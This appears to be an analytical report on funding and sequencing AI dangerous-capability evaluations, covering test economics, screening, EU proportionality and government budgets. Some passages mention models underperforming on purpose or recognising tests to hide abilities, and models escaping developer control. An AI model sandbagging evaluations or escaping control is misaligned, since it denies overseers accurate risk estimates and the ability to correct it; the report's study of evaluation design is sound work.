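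Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. AISI notes that developers permanently lose the ability to monitor users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. Suppose that publishing would be worth $100 million to users and that the model has a 0.5% chance of carrying a danger that would cause $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $50 million, so publishing now appears to have a net benefit of $50 million.

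Suppose the developer can wait three months for the result of the illustrative test and publish only if it is negative. Waiting costs users $15 million and the test costs $2 million. The expected net benefit is still higher, at about $63 million, because the developer can decide not to publish if the result is positive.

If the company offered the same model only through its own servers, it would do better to release the model at once, test it while people were using it, and add safeguards or withdraw it after a bad result. Three months of exposure would add an expected $7.5 million of harm, half the cost of waiting. The case for testing first is therefore much stronger for downloadable models.

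### Starting before the need is clear

A developer can wait three months for a result only if somebody has already built the test. Building one can take more than a year, as it did for the trial with 153 novices. An easier test may give only about eight months' warning, as AISI's small network did. If the builders of a harder test start only after such a warning and need a year, the test will be ready four months after the danger arrives. With the illustrative numbers, those four months cost $1.6 billion.

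Starting a test six months sooner can be worth funding even if a dangerous model is unlikely to arrive by the time the test is ready. The chance only has to be above about 0.4%. If one did arrive by then, the early start would save $1.92 billion, allowing for the 20% of dangerous models that the test misses. If none did, it might waste the $2.4 million spent on building the test, plus an expected $5 million on false alarms for one extra model.

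Bova and colleagues add that starting late costs more, because testers have to reach the same sensitivity in less time and with fewer past results to show how fast the danger is growing. Since skilled teams are scarce, extra money may not make up for the lost months.

A good argument for waiting, though, is that testers can aim later tests better. In Bova and colleagues' model, a funder who knew exactly how danger would rise should put all the money into tests at and just below the next level of danger. A test designed a year ahead may measure the wrong skill or be too easy for AI models by the time it is ready.

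Suppose a test started now would detect 50% of dangerous models, while one started six months later would detect 80%. If the danger appears as the first test becomes ready and lasts 20 months, the early test saves $4 billion on average and the later one saves $4.48 billion, so waiting is better if only one is built. Building both saves $5.68 billion, $1.2 billion more than the later test alone. But at the break-even prior, that extra saving is worth only $7.5 million, barely more than the cost of building the early test and of its false alarms.

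The result reverses if a downloadable model catches up within six months. The later test then comes too late for safeguards to help, while the early one still saves $1.2 billion. Waiting for a better test makes sense for capabilities that spread slowly, but probably not for hacking.

A funder can also split the work into two stages. Recruiting staff, getting ethics approval and building secure facilities take a long time and depend little on which skill the test will measure. Testers could start on these straight away and choose the test tasks as late as possible.

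### Warnings that nobody acts on

All these savings depend on somebody responding promptly. If the chance of that is only one in four, a month's earlier warning is worth $100 million instead of $400 million.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines why developers might not act on warnings. In the model, two competing developers each have a private warning system and decide whether to pay for a safety project and whether to show their evidence to the other. Both set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their place in the race, so even compelling warnings fail to produce coordinated action.

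Two developers can both fail to act on a warning even when each would gain if they acted together. Suppose that responding costs each one $50 million if both respond, but $500 million if it responds alone and loses customers. Each would bear $1 billion of the harm if its own model proved dangerous, and responding prevents 80% of that. Both gain from responding together once the chance of danger is above 6.25%, but a developer that expects its rival to do nothing would respond only above 62.5%. A warning that put the chance at 30% could therefore leave both waiting. An agreement to respond together would help, whereas a more accurate test would help only if it raised the estimate above 62.5%.

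Developers may also distrust each other's warnings. According to the ICML model, a developer can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing it selectively to make a danger look worse. A warning is most credible when the rival developer is close to being able to verify it. This is a reason to fund outside testers who can examine both developers' AI systems.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models two developers, one of which finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. Publishing the evidence would let defenders prepare, but it could also lead the rival to infer that the first developer is ahead and speed up its own research. In the model, the most advanced developers have the most to lose from this, so they keep quiet more often.

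In Ding's model, a developer whose only reward for warning others is a lower chance of harm to itself will do so only if defenders' preparations reduce the danger by more than the rival's haste increases it. Its voluntary warnings therefore reduce the expected risk of an accident. If developers are paid to publish warnings, this may no longer hold. A moderate payment may produce more warnings while also making rivals more likely to speed up after each one, so a funder who measured the benefit by counting published warnings would overestimate it.

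Even a real disaster might not slow developers down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. A limited disaster makes the developers more worried but has little effect on the race unless it also changes what they stand to gain or lose, for example by leading governments to impose liability. In some cases the disaster makes them go faster. These models are all theoretical, and none measures how often real companies ignore warnings. But in all of them incentives can cancel the value of good evidence, so money for earlier tests may achieve little without an agreement or a law about what happens after a test finds a danger.

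### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can act on an early warning without withholding its model from everyone. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy of giving a new model to defenders first and to the public later.

Their model is a race over software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait about 63 days for users to install it. The attacker has to find the same flaw and write a working exploit, or work backwards from the patch. Each weekly attempt at a stage succeeds with a probability that depends on which AI model the player has. The researchers estimated these probabilities using a panel of five experts simulated by GPT-5.1.

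When both sides get each new model at the same time, progress hardly helps the defender. Moving both from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview raises the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34, because the attacker has fewer steps to complete. The defender does benefit from having a better model than the attacker. With Mythos Preview, the best policy in the main example gives defenders about 168 days of exclusive access, which brings the attack frequency back down to 0.27.

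Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, when it gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the model to find and fix 271 security flaws before any public release, about ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6.

The exact length of the head start is less reliable than the general result. It depends on the cost of delay, which Landolt and colleagues chose from a range where the decision was close, and it falls from 168 days to 84 if there is one flaw instead of two. Early access was still the best policy in 80% to 95% of their simulations when they varied the panel's estimates. Their model also leaves out rival developers. If a downloadable AI model with the same hacking ability appeared four months after Mythos Preview, attackers would have it well before the 168 days were over.

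Defenders need part of that time to distribute patches. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the downloadable model GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them.

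## Starting with cheap tests and moving to costly ones

The quickest tests for dangerous capabilities are usually the least conclusive. Testers can run a quick test first as a screen, and pay for a slower, more realistic one only if the result gives them a reason to. In biology, the screen might be a written exam. If a model does well on it, testers could move on to realistic tasks, such as interpreting raw laboratory data, and finally to an uplift trial.

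A screening test is useful if failing it is strong evidence that a model is safe. A model that can't answer basic questions about growing viruses is unlikely to guide somebody through the work. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that automated tests are poor at modelling how people would misuse a model, through interaction and trial and error.

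Doctors often test in this order too. According to *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, they typically screen for HIV with a highly sensitive test that catches nearly everyone who might be infected, then confirm the positives with a highly specific one. The second test can be expensive because only patients who test positive on the first need it.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar sequence at AI companies. A developer first compares the new model's scores with those of a model it has already judged safe to release, which takes days. If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer tests for the bottleneck skill, which takes up to a couple of weeks. If the model has the skill, the developer may then simulate a large part of an attack, for example in an uplift trial. Some developers run these stages in parallel.

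Developers can decide in advance when to move to a costlier test, such as after a certain rise in scores or a certain time since the last thorough assessment. A new kind of ability may also justify a costlier test, even if the model's general scores are unremarkable. A surprisingly low score may justify one too, because the first test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

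### A $20,000 screen before the $2 million test

In the running example, suppose a $20,000 screen flags 95% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones. Only flagged models get the $2 million test, and the developer responds only if both tests flag the model. At the break-even prior of 0.625%, the screen flags about 30% of all models, so the expected cost of testing falls from $2 million to about $0.63 million per model.

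The two tests together catch 76% of dangerous models (0.95 × 0.80), down from 80%. If their errors are independent, they raise a false alarm for 3% of harmless models (0.3 × 0.1), down from 10%. The next table shows how each result changes the probability that the model has the capability.

| Result so far | Probability of the capability | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 0.625% | Run the screen |
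| Cleared by the screen | 0.045% | Release |
| Flagged by the screen | 1.95% | Run the $2 million test |
| Flagged by the screen, then cleared by the test | 0.44% | Release |
| Flagged by both | 13.7% | Respond |

The $2 million test is worth its price only within a range that starts at about 0.11%. The developer stops testing after a clear screen because 0.045% is below that range, but continues after a flag because a flag puts the model inside it.

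After two flags the developer should add safeguards at once, but an uplift trial could still help it decide whether to withdraw the model. In the earlier example, withdrawal was better than safeguards only if the probability that the model had the capability was above 22.5%. If the trial had the same error rates as the $2 million test and its errors were independent, a third flag would raise the probability to about 56%. Being able to withdraw the model on that evidence is worth more than $100 million, far more than the trial's cost of about $2 million. If the trial cleared the model, the probability would still be 3.4%, high enough to keep the safeguards.

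### When both tests make the same mistakes

Adding the screen raises the net gain from testing by about $2.9 million if the two tests' errors are independent, but lowers it by about $0.6 million if both tests raise the same false alarms.

| Effect of adding the screen | Independent false alarms | Same false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Less spent on testing | +$1.37m | +$1.37m |
| Fewer false alarms | +$3.48m | $0 |
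| More missed dangers | −$1.99m | −$1.99m |
| Total | +$2.86m | −$0.62m |

If the two tests' errors are independent, the screen clears 70% of the harmless models that the $2 million test would have flagged, and the developer avoids a $50 million response for each. If both tests give false alarms on the same models, the screen prevents no unnecessary responses. It still clears some dangerous models that the $2 million test would have caught, and those misses cost more than the screen saves on testing.

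*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives the general formulas:

Combined sensitivity = sensitivity of test 1 × sensitivity of test 2 + covariance among dangerous models

Combined false positive rate = false positive rate of test 1 × false positive rate of test 2 + covariance among harmless models

The study's formulas refer to infected and healthy animals. The covariance is how much more often both tests flag the same model than they would if they were independent. Shared errors can therefore help as well as hurt. If the screen missed only dangerous models that the $2 million test would also miss, combined sensitivity would stay at 80%. Using the screen would then gain $1.37 million, even if both tests raised the same false alarms.

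Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, warn that a sequence's accuracy depends on how the tests' errors are related, and cite work showing that an extra test can make the whole sequence worse. Testers who have studied each test only on its own can't tell whether adding another will help or hurt.

Tests of the same kind are the most likely to share errors. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on animal diagnosis, notes that tests based on similar principles tend to agree on wrong diagnoses more often. Two written biology exams would probably flag many of the same harmless models because both test book knowledge. A laboratory trial is a better check on an exam because it requires something other than book knowledge, as the novice trial showed.

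The screen can be worth its cost even if the errors aren't fully independent. With the illustrative numbers, it only has to clear about one in eight of the harmless models that the $2 million second test would flag. If the second test cost more than about $2.9 million, the screen would be worth its cost even if it cleared none of them.

Screens are most useful when the prior is low. Adding this one lowers the prior at which testing becomes worthwhile from 0.11% to about 0.035%. Above a prior of about 1.5%, the screen does more harm than good, even if errors are independent, because it clears too many dangerous models. The developer should then go straight to the $2 million test.

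The first screen also shouldn't be too cheap, because later tests can't catch a model it wrongly clears. If spending $200,000 instead of $20,000 raised the screen's sensitivity from 95% to 99%, the extra $180,000 would save about $1.6 million.

### Suitable, necessary and balanced

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for severe risks, but a principle of EU law called proportionality limits how much testing the regulator can demand. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain how the principle might apply. Their article in *Science* grew out of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, where several of them work, though they write in a personal capacity.

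The principle has three parts. An evaluation is *suitable* if it gives enough information about the risk to serve the law's purpose. It is *necessary* if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. It is *balanced* if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit.

Mougan and colleagues judge an evaluation's suitability by asking whether it is realistic, sensitive, specific and rigorous. They use "sensitive" and "specific" differently from medical statisticians. By "sensitive" they mean that the evaluation can detect meaningful changes in a model's performance, which it can't do if every model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. By "specific" they mean that it measures something relevant to the risk, such as a step in an attack.

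To judge whether an evaluation is necessary, a regulator can plot its burden against its effectiveness, alongside those of the alternatives. Burden includes money, time, computing and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of a model. Each testing method forms a curve, because a tester can usually make an evaluation more effective by accepting more burden, for example by adding tasks or improving the scaffold. The best available evaluations at each level of burden form a frontier. Any evaluation off the frontier is unnecessary, because the regulator could get at least as much information with less burden.

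The three tests in the rodent example cost $200,000, $2 million and $20 million, and each is more accurate than the cheaper ones, so all three are on the frontier. A $3 million test with the same error rates as the $2 million one would be off it. The frontier doesn't show which of the three to choose, so the regulator has to weigh accuracy against burden. At the break-even prior, the $2 million test has the largest net gain.

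The $20 million evaluation might well pass the legal test of proportionality too, since its benefits exceed its costs by $17.3 million. That test rules out clearly excessive demands but leaves the regulator some discretion, so a lawful evaluation isn't necessarily the best one.

Mougan and colleagues also say that regulators should weigh the burden relative to a developer's size and capacity. This is understandable, because a $2 million test could bankrupt a start-up. But a small company's dangerous model can do as much harm as a large company's. If the test has a net gain of $32.8 million for society, a public subsidy would be better than a weaker test.

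### Three cyber tests

To show how the framework might work, Mougan and colleagues consider the risk that an attacker uses AI to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing tests.

HonestCyberEval is the cheapest test. Testers insert flaws into software and show the model the relevant pieces of code. A real attacker wouldn't get this help, so success is only a weak sign of danger. But a model that fails even with this help is unlikely to find and exploit a flaw alone.

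BountyBench tests models under conditions closer to those in which security experts work. It covers more steps of an attack, so testers can see where a model fails, but they have to set up and coordinate several systems.

CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws, so its results are statistically more reliable. It also appears to be the most expensive.

Each method offers some evaluations that neither of the others can match at the same burden, so all three are on the frontier. A regulator might require only HonestCyberEval at first, and add BountyBench or CyberGym if there were signs of higher risk. Mougan and colleagues give no prices or error rates, and say the actual choice would depend on the model and its use. They also don't examine whether the three tests share false alarms, which is quite possible because all three involve a model working on software flaws in a controlled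 environment.

### The precautionary principle in EU law

The precautionary principle in EU law is more flexible than a rule of responding to every model until it is proven safe. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that authorities may invoke the principle when a scientific evaluation has identified a possible danger but can't determine the risk with enough certainty. Their measures must still be proportionate, and they must examine the costs and benefits and review the measures as the science develops. These measures can include funding research, so paying for an evaluation can itself be a precaution.

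Scientific uncertainty can also give authorities more freedom to act. Bodson (2025) describes two cases about Covid-19 restrictions, *Nordic Info* and *LDL*, in which courts applied the precautionary principle. Nobody yet knew for certain how the virus spread or which measures worked best, so the courts gave national authorities wider discretion to restrict free movement. Uncertainty about the danger might likewise strengthen a regulator's case if a developer challenged a demand for AI testing.

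Mougan and colleagues use staged testing to reconcile precaution with proportionality. The regulator starts with the lightest test and demands more only if the result is unclear or worrying. When comparing burden with benefit, the regulator gives considerable weight to continuing until evaluators are adequately confident in their risk estimate.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers follows a similar pattern. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code run lighter tests at points they chose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training or before giving more users access, and test more deeply if the results warrant it. They must also complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the EU market, although they needn't repeat earlier work that still applies.

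If a developer waits to act until evaluators are confident, testing can conflict with precaution. At a prior of 5%, the developer in the example should add the safeguards first, then use further tests to decide whether to lift them.

Mougan and colleagues leave three questions for researchers: how much information an evaluation must provide to be suitable, when two evaluations are equally effective, and how to reduce the burden without losing information. They also accept that the final balance requires a value judgment. Calculating net gains would make that judgment more explicit, but it requires uncertain estimates of the prior, the loss and the error rates.

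Their definition of burden also leaves out the cost of unnecessary responses. It covers only building and running an evaluation. In the two-stage example, the screen saves $1.37 million on testing and $3.48 million on unnecessary responses, so a regulator who compared only the burden of testing would miss most of the screen's value.

### When every model passes the screen

A screen saves money only if some models score too low on it to need the costly test, and fewer do as models improve. If the illustrative screen flagged every model, the expected cost of testing would rise from $0.63 million to $2.02 million. Staff might be a tighter limit than money. A team that could run six costly tests a year could handle about 20 models with the original screen, but only six if the screen flagged every model.

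Writing for METR, Righetti argues that biology has largely reached this point, with models now outscoring experts on most exams. More practical tests also soon stop being useful. According to *LifeSciBench*, current models have mastered most of BixBench, a 2025 set of computational biology tasks. In cybersecurity, a model that can break into AISI's Zero Energy network would almost certainly do well on a test like HonestCyberEval.

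Once quick screening tests stop working, the verdict depends on slower, more subjective ones. In 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model did not cross its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the later Mythos 5.1, agrees that the model probably doesn't cross the threshold. But it objects that the verdict relies heavily on time-consuming work by a few experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

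The review also questions one of the automated tests, in which models design RNA sequences. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had up to one million tokens, worth about $50 at the price of a comparable model. The reviewers estimate that the humans had 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model, so the model's score may understate its ability. If so, the test would be a poor screen even though models can still fail it.

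Testers can replace screening tests that have become too easy with harder ones. The review recommends new automated tests of the bottlenecks to a chemical or biological attack. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives another reason to keep automated tests useful. The company can now improve a model without a major new training run, so it needs tests that it can repeat often. It combines these tests with expert-led "deep dives".

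### Trials twice a year

Righetti's proposed trials, perhaps two a year, would check whether the cheaper tests still work. Testers would compare models' scores on an exam with how much those models helped people in the laboratory. If high-scoring models gave little help, the exam would be raising false alarms, and testers could raise the cutoff or replace the exam. If models with middling scores helped a lot, the cutoff would be too high. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends reporting how well people and the AI each do alone and how well they do together, which would make this comparison easier.

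A trial can also show which skill a new screen should measure. Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined a DNA task from the 2025 biology trial. The original analysis counted 56 of 60 participants with AI as requesting the right fragments, but many had also requested wrong ones. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used both a fragment combination and a method that could work, and 12 of those succeeded. Choosing the fragments needs no laboratory work, so an automated test could measure that skill cheaply.

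To put a rough value on this kind of checking, suppose the two illustrative tests are equally likely to have independent false alarms or identical ones. Keeping the screen then gains an average of $1.1 million per model. A developer that knew which case was true could drop the screen when the false alarms were identical, raising the average gain to $1.4 million. The extra $0.3 million per model would pay for a $1.9 million trial after seven models, but one trial would rarely settle the question because it covers only a few models.

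Companies could share the cost of the trials, or government institutes could run them. Righetti also suggests a continuous trial for periods that need constant evidence, with new participants joining as new models come out. The Frontier Model Forum likewise suggests running such studies periodically to assess overall risk, because they may be too demanding to repeat for every model. The results would go out of date quickly, though, as newer models give better advice.

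Righetti's plan depends on the developer being able to reverse a release to a meaningful degree. For example, a model that the illustrative screen flagged and the $2 million test then cleared still has a 0.44% chance of having the capability. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can still add safeguards when the next trial's results arrive six months after release. At the $400 million a month assumed earlier, waiting for those results causes an expected $11 million of preventable harm. If the trial then detects the danger, responding saves an expected $25 million.

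If the developer has published the weights, the trial can't save any of that. But downloadable models have recently lagged behind the best closed ones by about three to seven months, so a twice-yearly trial might already have covered a closed model of similar ability. The developer could use that result before publishing if the trial had tested the closed model without its safeguards. The developer would also have to allow for abilities users could add by training the downloaded model further.

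## Dividing a budget among risk categories

A funder usually has to divide one budget among tests for several dangers, such as biological misuse, hacking and loss of control, where an AI model acts against its developer's wishes and people struggle to stop it. Early spending in each category reveals more than later spending, so the funder should divide the budget so that the last dollar in each category buys the same expected reduction in loss. If the last dollar bought a larger reduction in hacking than in biology, moving a dollar from biology to hacking would reduce the total expected loss at no extra cost.

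### The allocation rule

To apply this, the funder needs a curve that links spending to detection. A convenient one is:

probability of detection = 1 − exp(−b/k)

Here b is the amount the funder spends on the category, and k measures how expensive the category is to test. Spending k detects 63% of dangerous models, spending 2k detects 86%, and spending 3k detects 95%. The detection model of Bova and colleagues produces this curve if each dollar adds the same amount of test sensitivity. Real curves are probably less smooth, as AISI's results on computing budgets suggest.

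Let V be the funder's expected gain from detecting every dangerous model in the category. It equals the prior probability that a model is dangerous times the net gain from a response, added up over the year's models. In the running example, four models at the break-even prior of 0.625% would give a V of about $200 million.

The expected benefit of spending b is V(1 − exp(−b/k)), and the next dollar adds (V/k) × exp(−b/k). If λ is the value of the last dollar, setting the two equal and solving for b gives:

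b = k × ln(V/(λk))

If V/k is less than λ, even the first dollar spent on the category brings too little benefit, so the category gets nothing. A funder with no cap keeps spending until the last dollar brings one dollar of benefit, so λ is 1. If there is a cap, the funder raises λ until total spending fits the budget.

The next table applies the rule to three categories with illustrative values, ignoring false alarms for now.

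| Category | V | k | Spending with no cap | Detection | Spending with a $20m cap | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | $200m | $5m | $18.4m | 97.5% | $12.4m | 92% |
| Cyber | $60m | $2m | $6.8m | 97% | $4.4m | 89% |
| Loss of control | $40m | $8m | $12.9m | 80% | $3.2m | 33% |
| Total | $300m | | $38.1m | | $20.0m | |

With the cap, λ is 3.35, so one more dollar of testing would prevent $3.35 of expected loss. The cap saves $18.1 million but loses $35.2 million of benefit.

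### Why the hardest category to test loses most

The cap cuts the budgets for biology and cyber by about a third, but the budget for loss of control by three-quarters. Under the formula, each category loses k × ln λ, so the amount cut is proportional to k.

Where testing is cheap, detection rises steeply with spending and then levels off, so a small cut returns the funder to the range where each extra dollar buys a lot of benefit. Where testing is expensive, detection rises more gradually, and over a wide range of spending each extra dollar buys between $1 and $3.35 of benefit. That spending is worthwhile when money is plentiful, but the funder gives up all of it under the cap.

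On these numbers, the funder is right to cut spending on loss of control. Keeping the full $12.9 million for it within the $20 million cap would leave biology only $5.5 million and reduce the total benefit by $51 million. Splitting the money equally would reduce the benefit by $22 million, but splitting it in proportion to the stakes, V, would reduce it by only about $0.5 million. In this example, a funder who has no estimate of k could therefore do nearly as well by using V alone.

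V is a guess, and an especially poor one for loss of control, because there are no past attacks to base it on. If V were $400 million instead of $40 million, loss of control should get $11.8 million of the capped budget. So a small testing budget doesn't mean the danger is small. The capped plan also leaves more preventable loss undetected in loss of control ($26.8 million) than in biology ($16.7 million), although biology's V is five times as large.

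A funder who repeats the calculation every year may also neglect the category it understands least, even though research on testing methods can lower that category's k. Suppose $2 million of research halved k for loss of control. If that money came out of the capped budget, the total benefit would rise by only about $1 million in the first year, but by about $9 million in each later year. So it can make sense to cut routine tests of loss of control while protecting research on how to test for it.

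If some models recognised tests and hid their abilities, evaluations might detect at most 70% of the dangerous ones, however much the funder spent. The funder should then multiply V by 0.7, which would reduce the budget for loss of control from $3.2 million to $1.9 million. The developer would have to rely more on precautions that don't depend on a test result.

### Set-up costs and false alarms

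The formula assumes that the first dollar is the most useful, but in practice the first million may go to recruitment, ethics approval and secure computers, which detect nothing by themselves. In the capped example, spending the $3.2 million on loss of control adds only $4.6 million more benefit than spending it on biology and cyber. If set-up for loss of control cost more than about $1.3 million, it would be better to drop the category. Without the cap, the category would be worth keeping at a set-up cost of up to about $19 million.

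Giving every category a small grant is often the worst plan, because each grant may be too small to fund a working programme. A funder who can't afford a working programme in a category should leave it to others or pool money with another funder.

False alarms have a similar effect. At the illustrative 10% rate and $50 million response cost, testing four models a year would lead to about $20 million of unnecessary spending in each category. That would make loss-of-control testing a net loss even without the cap, because its net gain before false alarms is only $19.1 million, while biology and cyber testing would still be well worth funding. The funder would need a loss-of-control test with fewer false alarms before paying for that category.

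### Shared tools and related abilities

Some spending helps several categories at once. Suppose a $1.5 million software platform for running agent tests would lower k by a quarter in both cyber and loss of control. Under the cap, buying it for only one category would lower the total benefit, by $1.2 million for cyber or $2.2 million for loss of control, because the money would have done more good as ordinary testing. Buying it for both would raise the total benefit by about $2 million. If a separate manager runs each category, neither will buy the platform, so somebody has to consider shared tools before dividing the budget.

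Dangerous abilities also tend to appear together. A model that can carry out a long attack on a network probably has much of the skill it would need to escape its developer's control. If cyber tests already reveal a quarter of the models that could escape control, V for separate loss-of-control tests falls from $40 million to $30 million, and their share of the capped budget falls from $3.2 million to $2.1 million.

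Responses overlap too. When a developer restricts access to a model because it can help with biology, the restriction may also keep hackers away. Adding up a full V for each category then counts some of the prevented harm twice.

### A reserve, and learning from early results

A funder will not foresee every danger, so it needs to keep some money uncommitted. Holding back $2 million of the $20 million would reduce the benefit in the three known categories by about $7.2 million. If there were a 10% chance of needing the reserve for a new danger, spending it would have to prevent $72 million of loss for the reserve to break even.

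That is a demanding standard, but the funder can relax it by setting a date on which unspent money goes back to the known categories. If late spending is three-quarters as useful as early spending, the reserve has to prevent only about $23 million in harm when it is needed.

Early results can also change the split. Suppose V for loss of control averages $40 million because there is a 10% chance that it is $400 million and a 90% chance that it is zero. A $1 million pilot that showed which value was correct would raise the expected benefit of the whole budget by about $16.5 million. If V was zero, the funder would move the money to biology and cyber, and if it was $400 million, loss of control would become one of the largest programmes. A real pilot would be less conclusive, but its benefit could be far below $16.5 million and still exceed its cost.

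This is a good reason not to commit the whole budget in January, but evaluators find it hard to hire people when their funding might end in June.

### More testing or better safeguards

Testing also competes with direct spending on safety, some of which improves the response itself. Suppose $5 million of engineering would raise the share of biological harm that a developer's safeguards prevent from 80% to 90%. With the capped testing plan, this would prevent another $23 million of loss a year. Spending the same $5 million on more tests, divided by the rule, would prevent about another $14 million. Improving the safeguards is the better use of the money, although without tests the developer wouldn't know which models needed them.

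Other spending protects the public regardless of what developers do, for example by detecting outbreaks sooner or fixing software flaws. In the running example, the year's four models would cause an expected $250 million of biological harm if nobody tested them. The capped testing plan and the usual safeguards would reduce that to about $67 million. A public defence that cut the harm by 2% would save $5 million without testing and $1.3 million with the testing plan and safeguards in place. To save as much per dollar as the last dollar of testing, $1 million of defence would have to remove about 5% of the remaining harm.

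This comparison understates the value of defence. A vaccine programme or a patched network also helps against natural disease, ordinary criminals and downloadable models that nobody tested. A fair comparison includes those benefits, which makes defence look better as dangerous abilities spread.

### How three governments divide the money

Public budgets seldom separate the two kinds of spending clearly. The table sorts some recent official sums by their main purpose.

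| | Mainly evaluation | Mainly defence |
|---|---|---|
| UK package, October 2026 | An additional £120m for AISI | £165m for biology, £130m for cyber |
| European AI Office tender, 2025 | €9.08m in six contracts | None |
| US budget request for 2027 | $28m for the federal testing centre, up from $11m | A cut of about $707m to the civilian cyber defence agency |

The United Kingdom is giving AISI extra money for testing new AI systems, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). For biology, it is funding a new AI Biosecurity Lab (£100 million) and disease surveillance and medical countermeasures (£65 million). For cyber security, it is funding a National Cyber Shield that will use AI agents to improve defences (£60 million) and a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure (£70 million).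 Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reports that these sums are part of a package of about £600 million, which also includes money for chip design and British AI companies.

The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes the new laboratory's initial work as detecting threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. The money therefore pays for defence against biological threats rather than for testing models, and much of it would be useful even if AI never helped an attacker. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised the laboratory up to £200 million, mostly in computing and model credits, which are less flexible than cash.

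On this count the government is putting about £2.50 into defence for every new pound it puts into evaluation. The Treasury justifies the security spending as a whole by saying that the country will gain economically from AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. It says what each sum is for but doesn't compare what another £10 million would achieve in each area. It also doesn't break down the £120 million to show how AISI will divide its tests between biology, cyber and loss of control.

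The European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, divided its testing money into contracts by risk. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a post by someone who works in EU procurement, lists the value of each contract.

| Contract | Value |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | €2.0m |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8m |
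| Loss of control | €1.8m |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2m |
| Social risks, such as discrimination | €1.2m |
| Shared software for testing agents | €1.08m |

The split is fairly even. The largest risk contract is worth 1.7 times the smallest, whereas in the capped example the largest share is nearly four times the smallest. The official tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), says the AI Office needs contractors to help it monitor companies and investigate risks under the law, but gives no reason for the amounts. An even split might still be sensible for a regulator that must be able to investigate every kind of risk the law covers, since it would need at least some expertise in each.

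The simple formula leaves out shared tools and reserves, but the tender provides for both. The software for testing agents is a shared tool with its own budget, so no single risk contract has to pay for it. The risk contracts include complex evaluations on demand, such as uplift trials, which serve as a kind of reserve.

The sums are small for the work they cover. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), an announcement from the nonprofit leading the team that won the contract for biological and related risks, says the work will take three years, so the contract comes to about €600,000 a year. One laboratory trial like the $1.9 million study with 153 novices would use most of the contract's total budget.

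That team includes SecureBio, which helped build the virology exam. SecureBio (2026) says it also has a contract to develop biological evaluations for the US government, so the two governments could in principle split the cost of a test. In its notice, however, the Commission asks for new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission. Secrecy keeps developers from training on the questions, but the governments may end up paying twice for similar work. Allied governments could share tests confidentially, although a flaw in a shared test would then mislead all of them.

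The US federal testing centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes Congress as providing "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work in 2026, with "up to" $10 million through CAISI. The $10 million was therefore a ceiling, but *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which asks the spending committees to prioritise this work, says that Congress gave NIST $55 million and allocated $10 million of it to CAISI.

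NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) puts CAISI's current funding at $11 million and sets out a plan to raise it to $28 million in 2027. The stated aims are faster AI innovation, worldwide adoption of American AI and dominance over foreign competitors. A centre with those aims may still run good safety tests, but there is no reason to expect it to divide its money among risks according to expected harm. The increase would also come out of a shrinking budget, since the request cuts NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

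The same request would cut about $707 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main civilian agency for cyber defence, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). That is about 42 times the increase for CAISI. Most of the agency's work has nothing to do with AI, and Congress is likely to change the request, but the proposed change is in the opposite direction to Britain's. Weaker defences could increase the damage from an AI-enabled attack, which CAISI's tests are meant to help prevent.

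CAISI's position is also unsettled. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee advanced a bill that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Withholding the research reduces the value of each dollar spent on it, because only the government can use the results.

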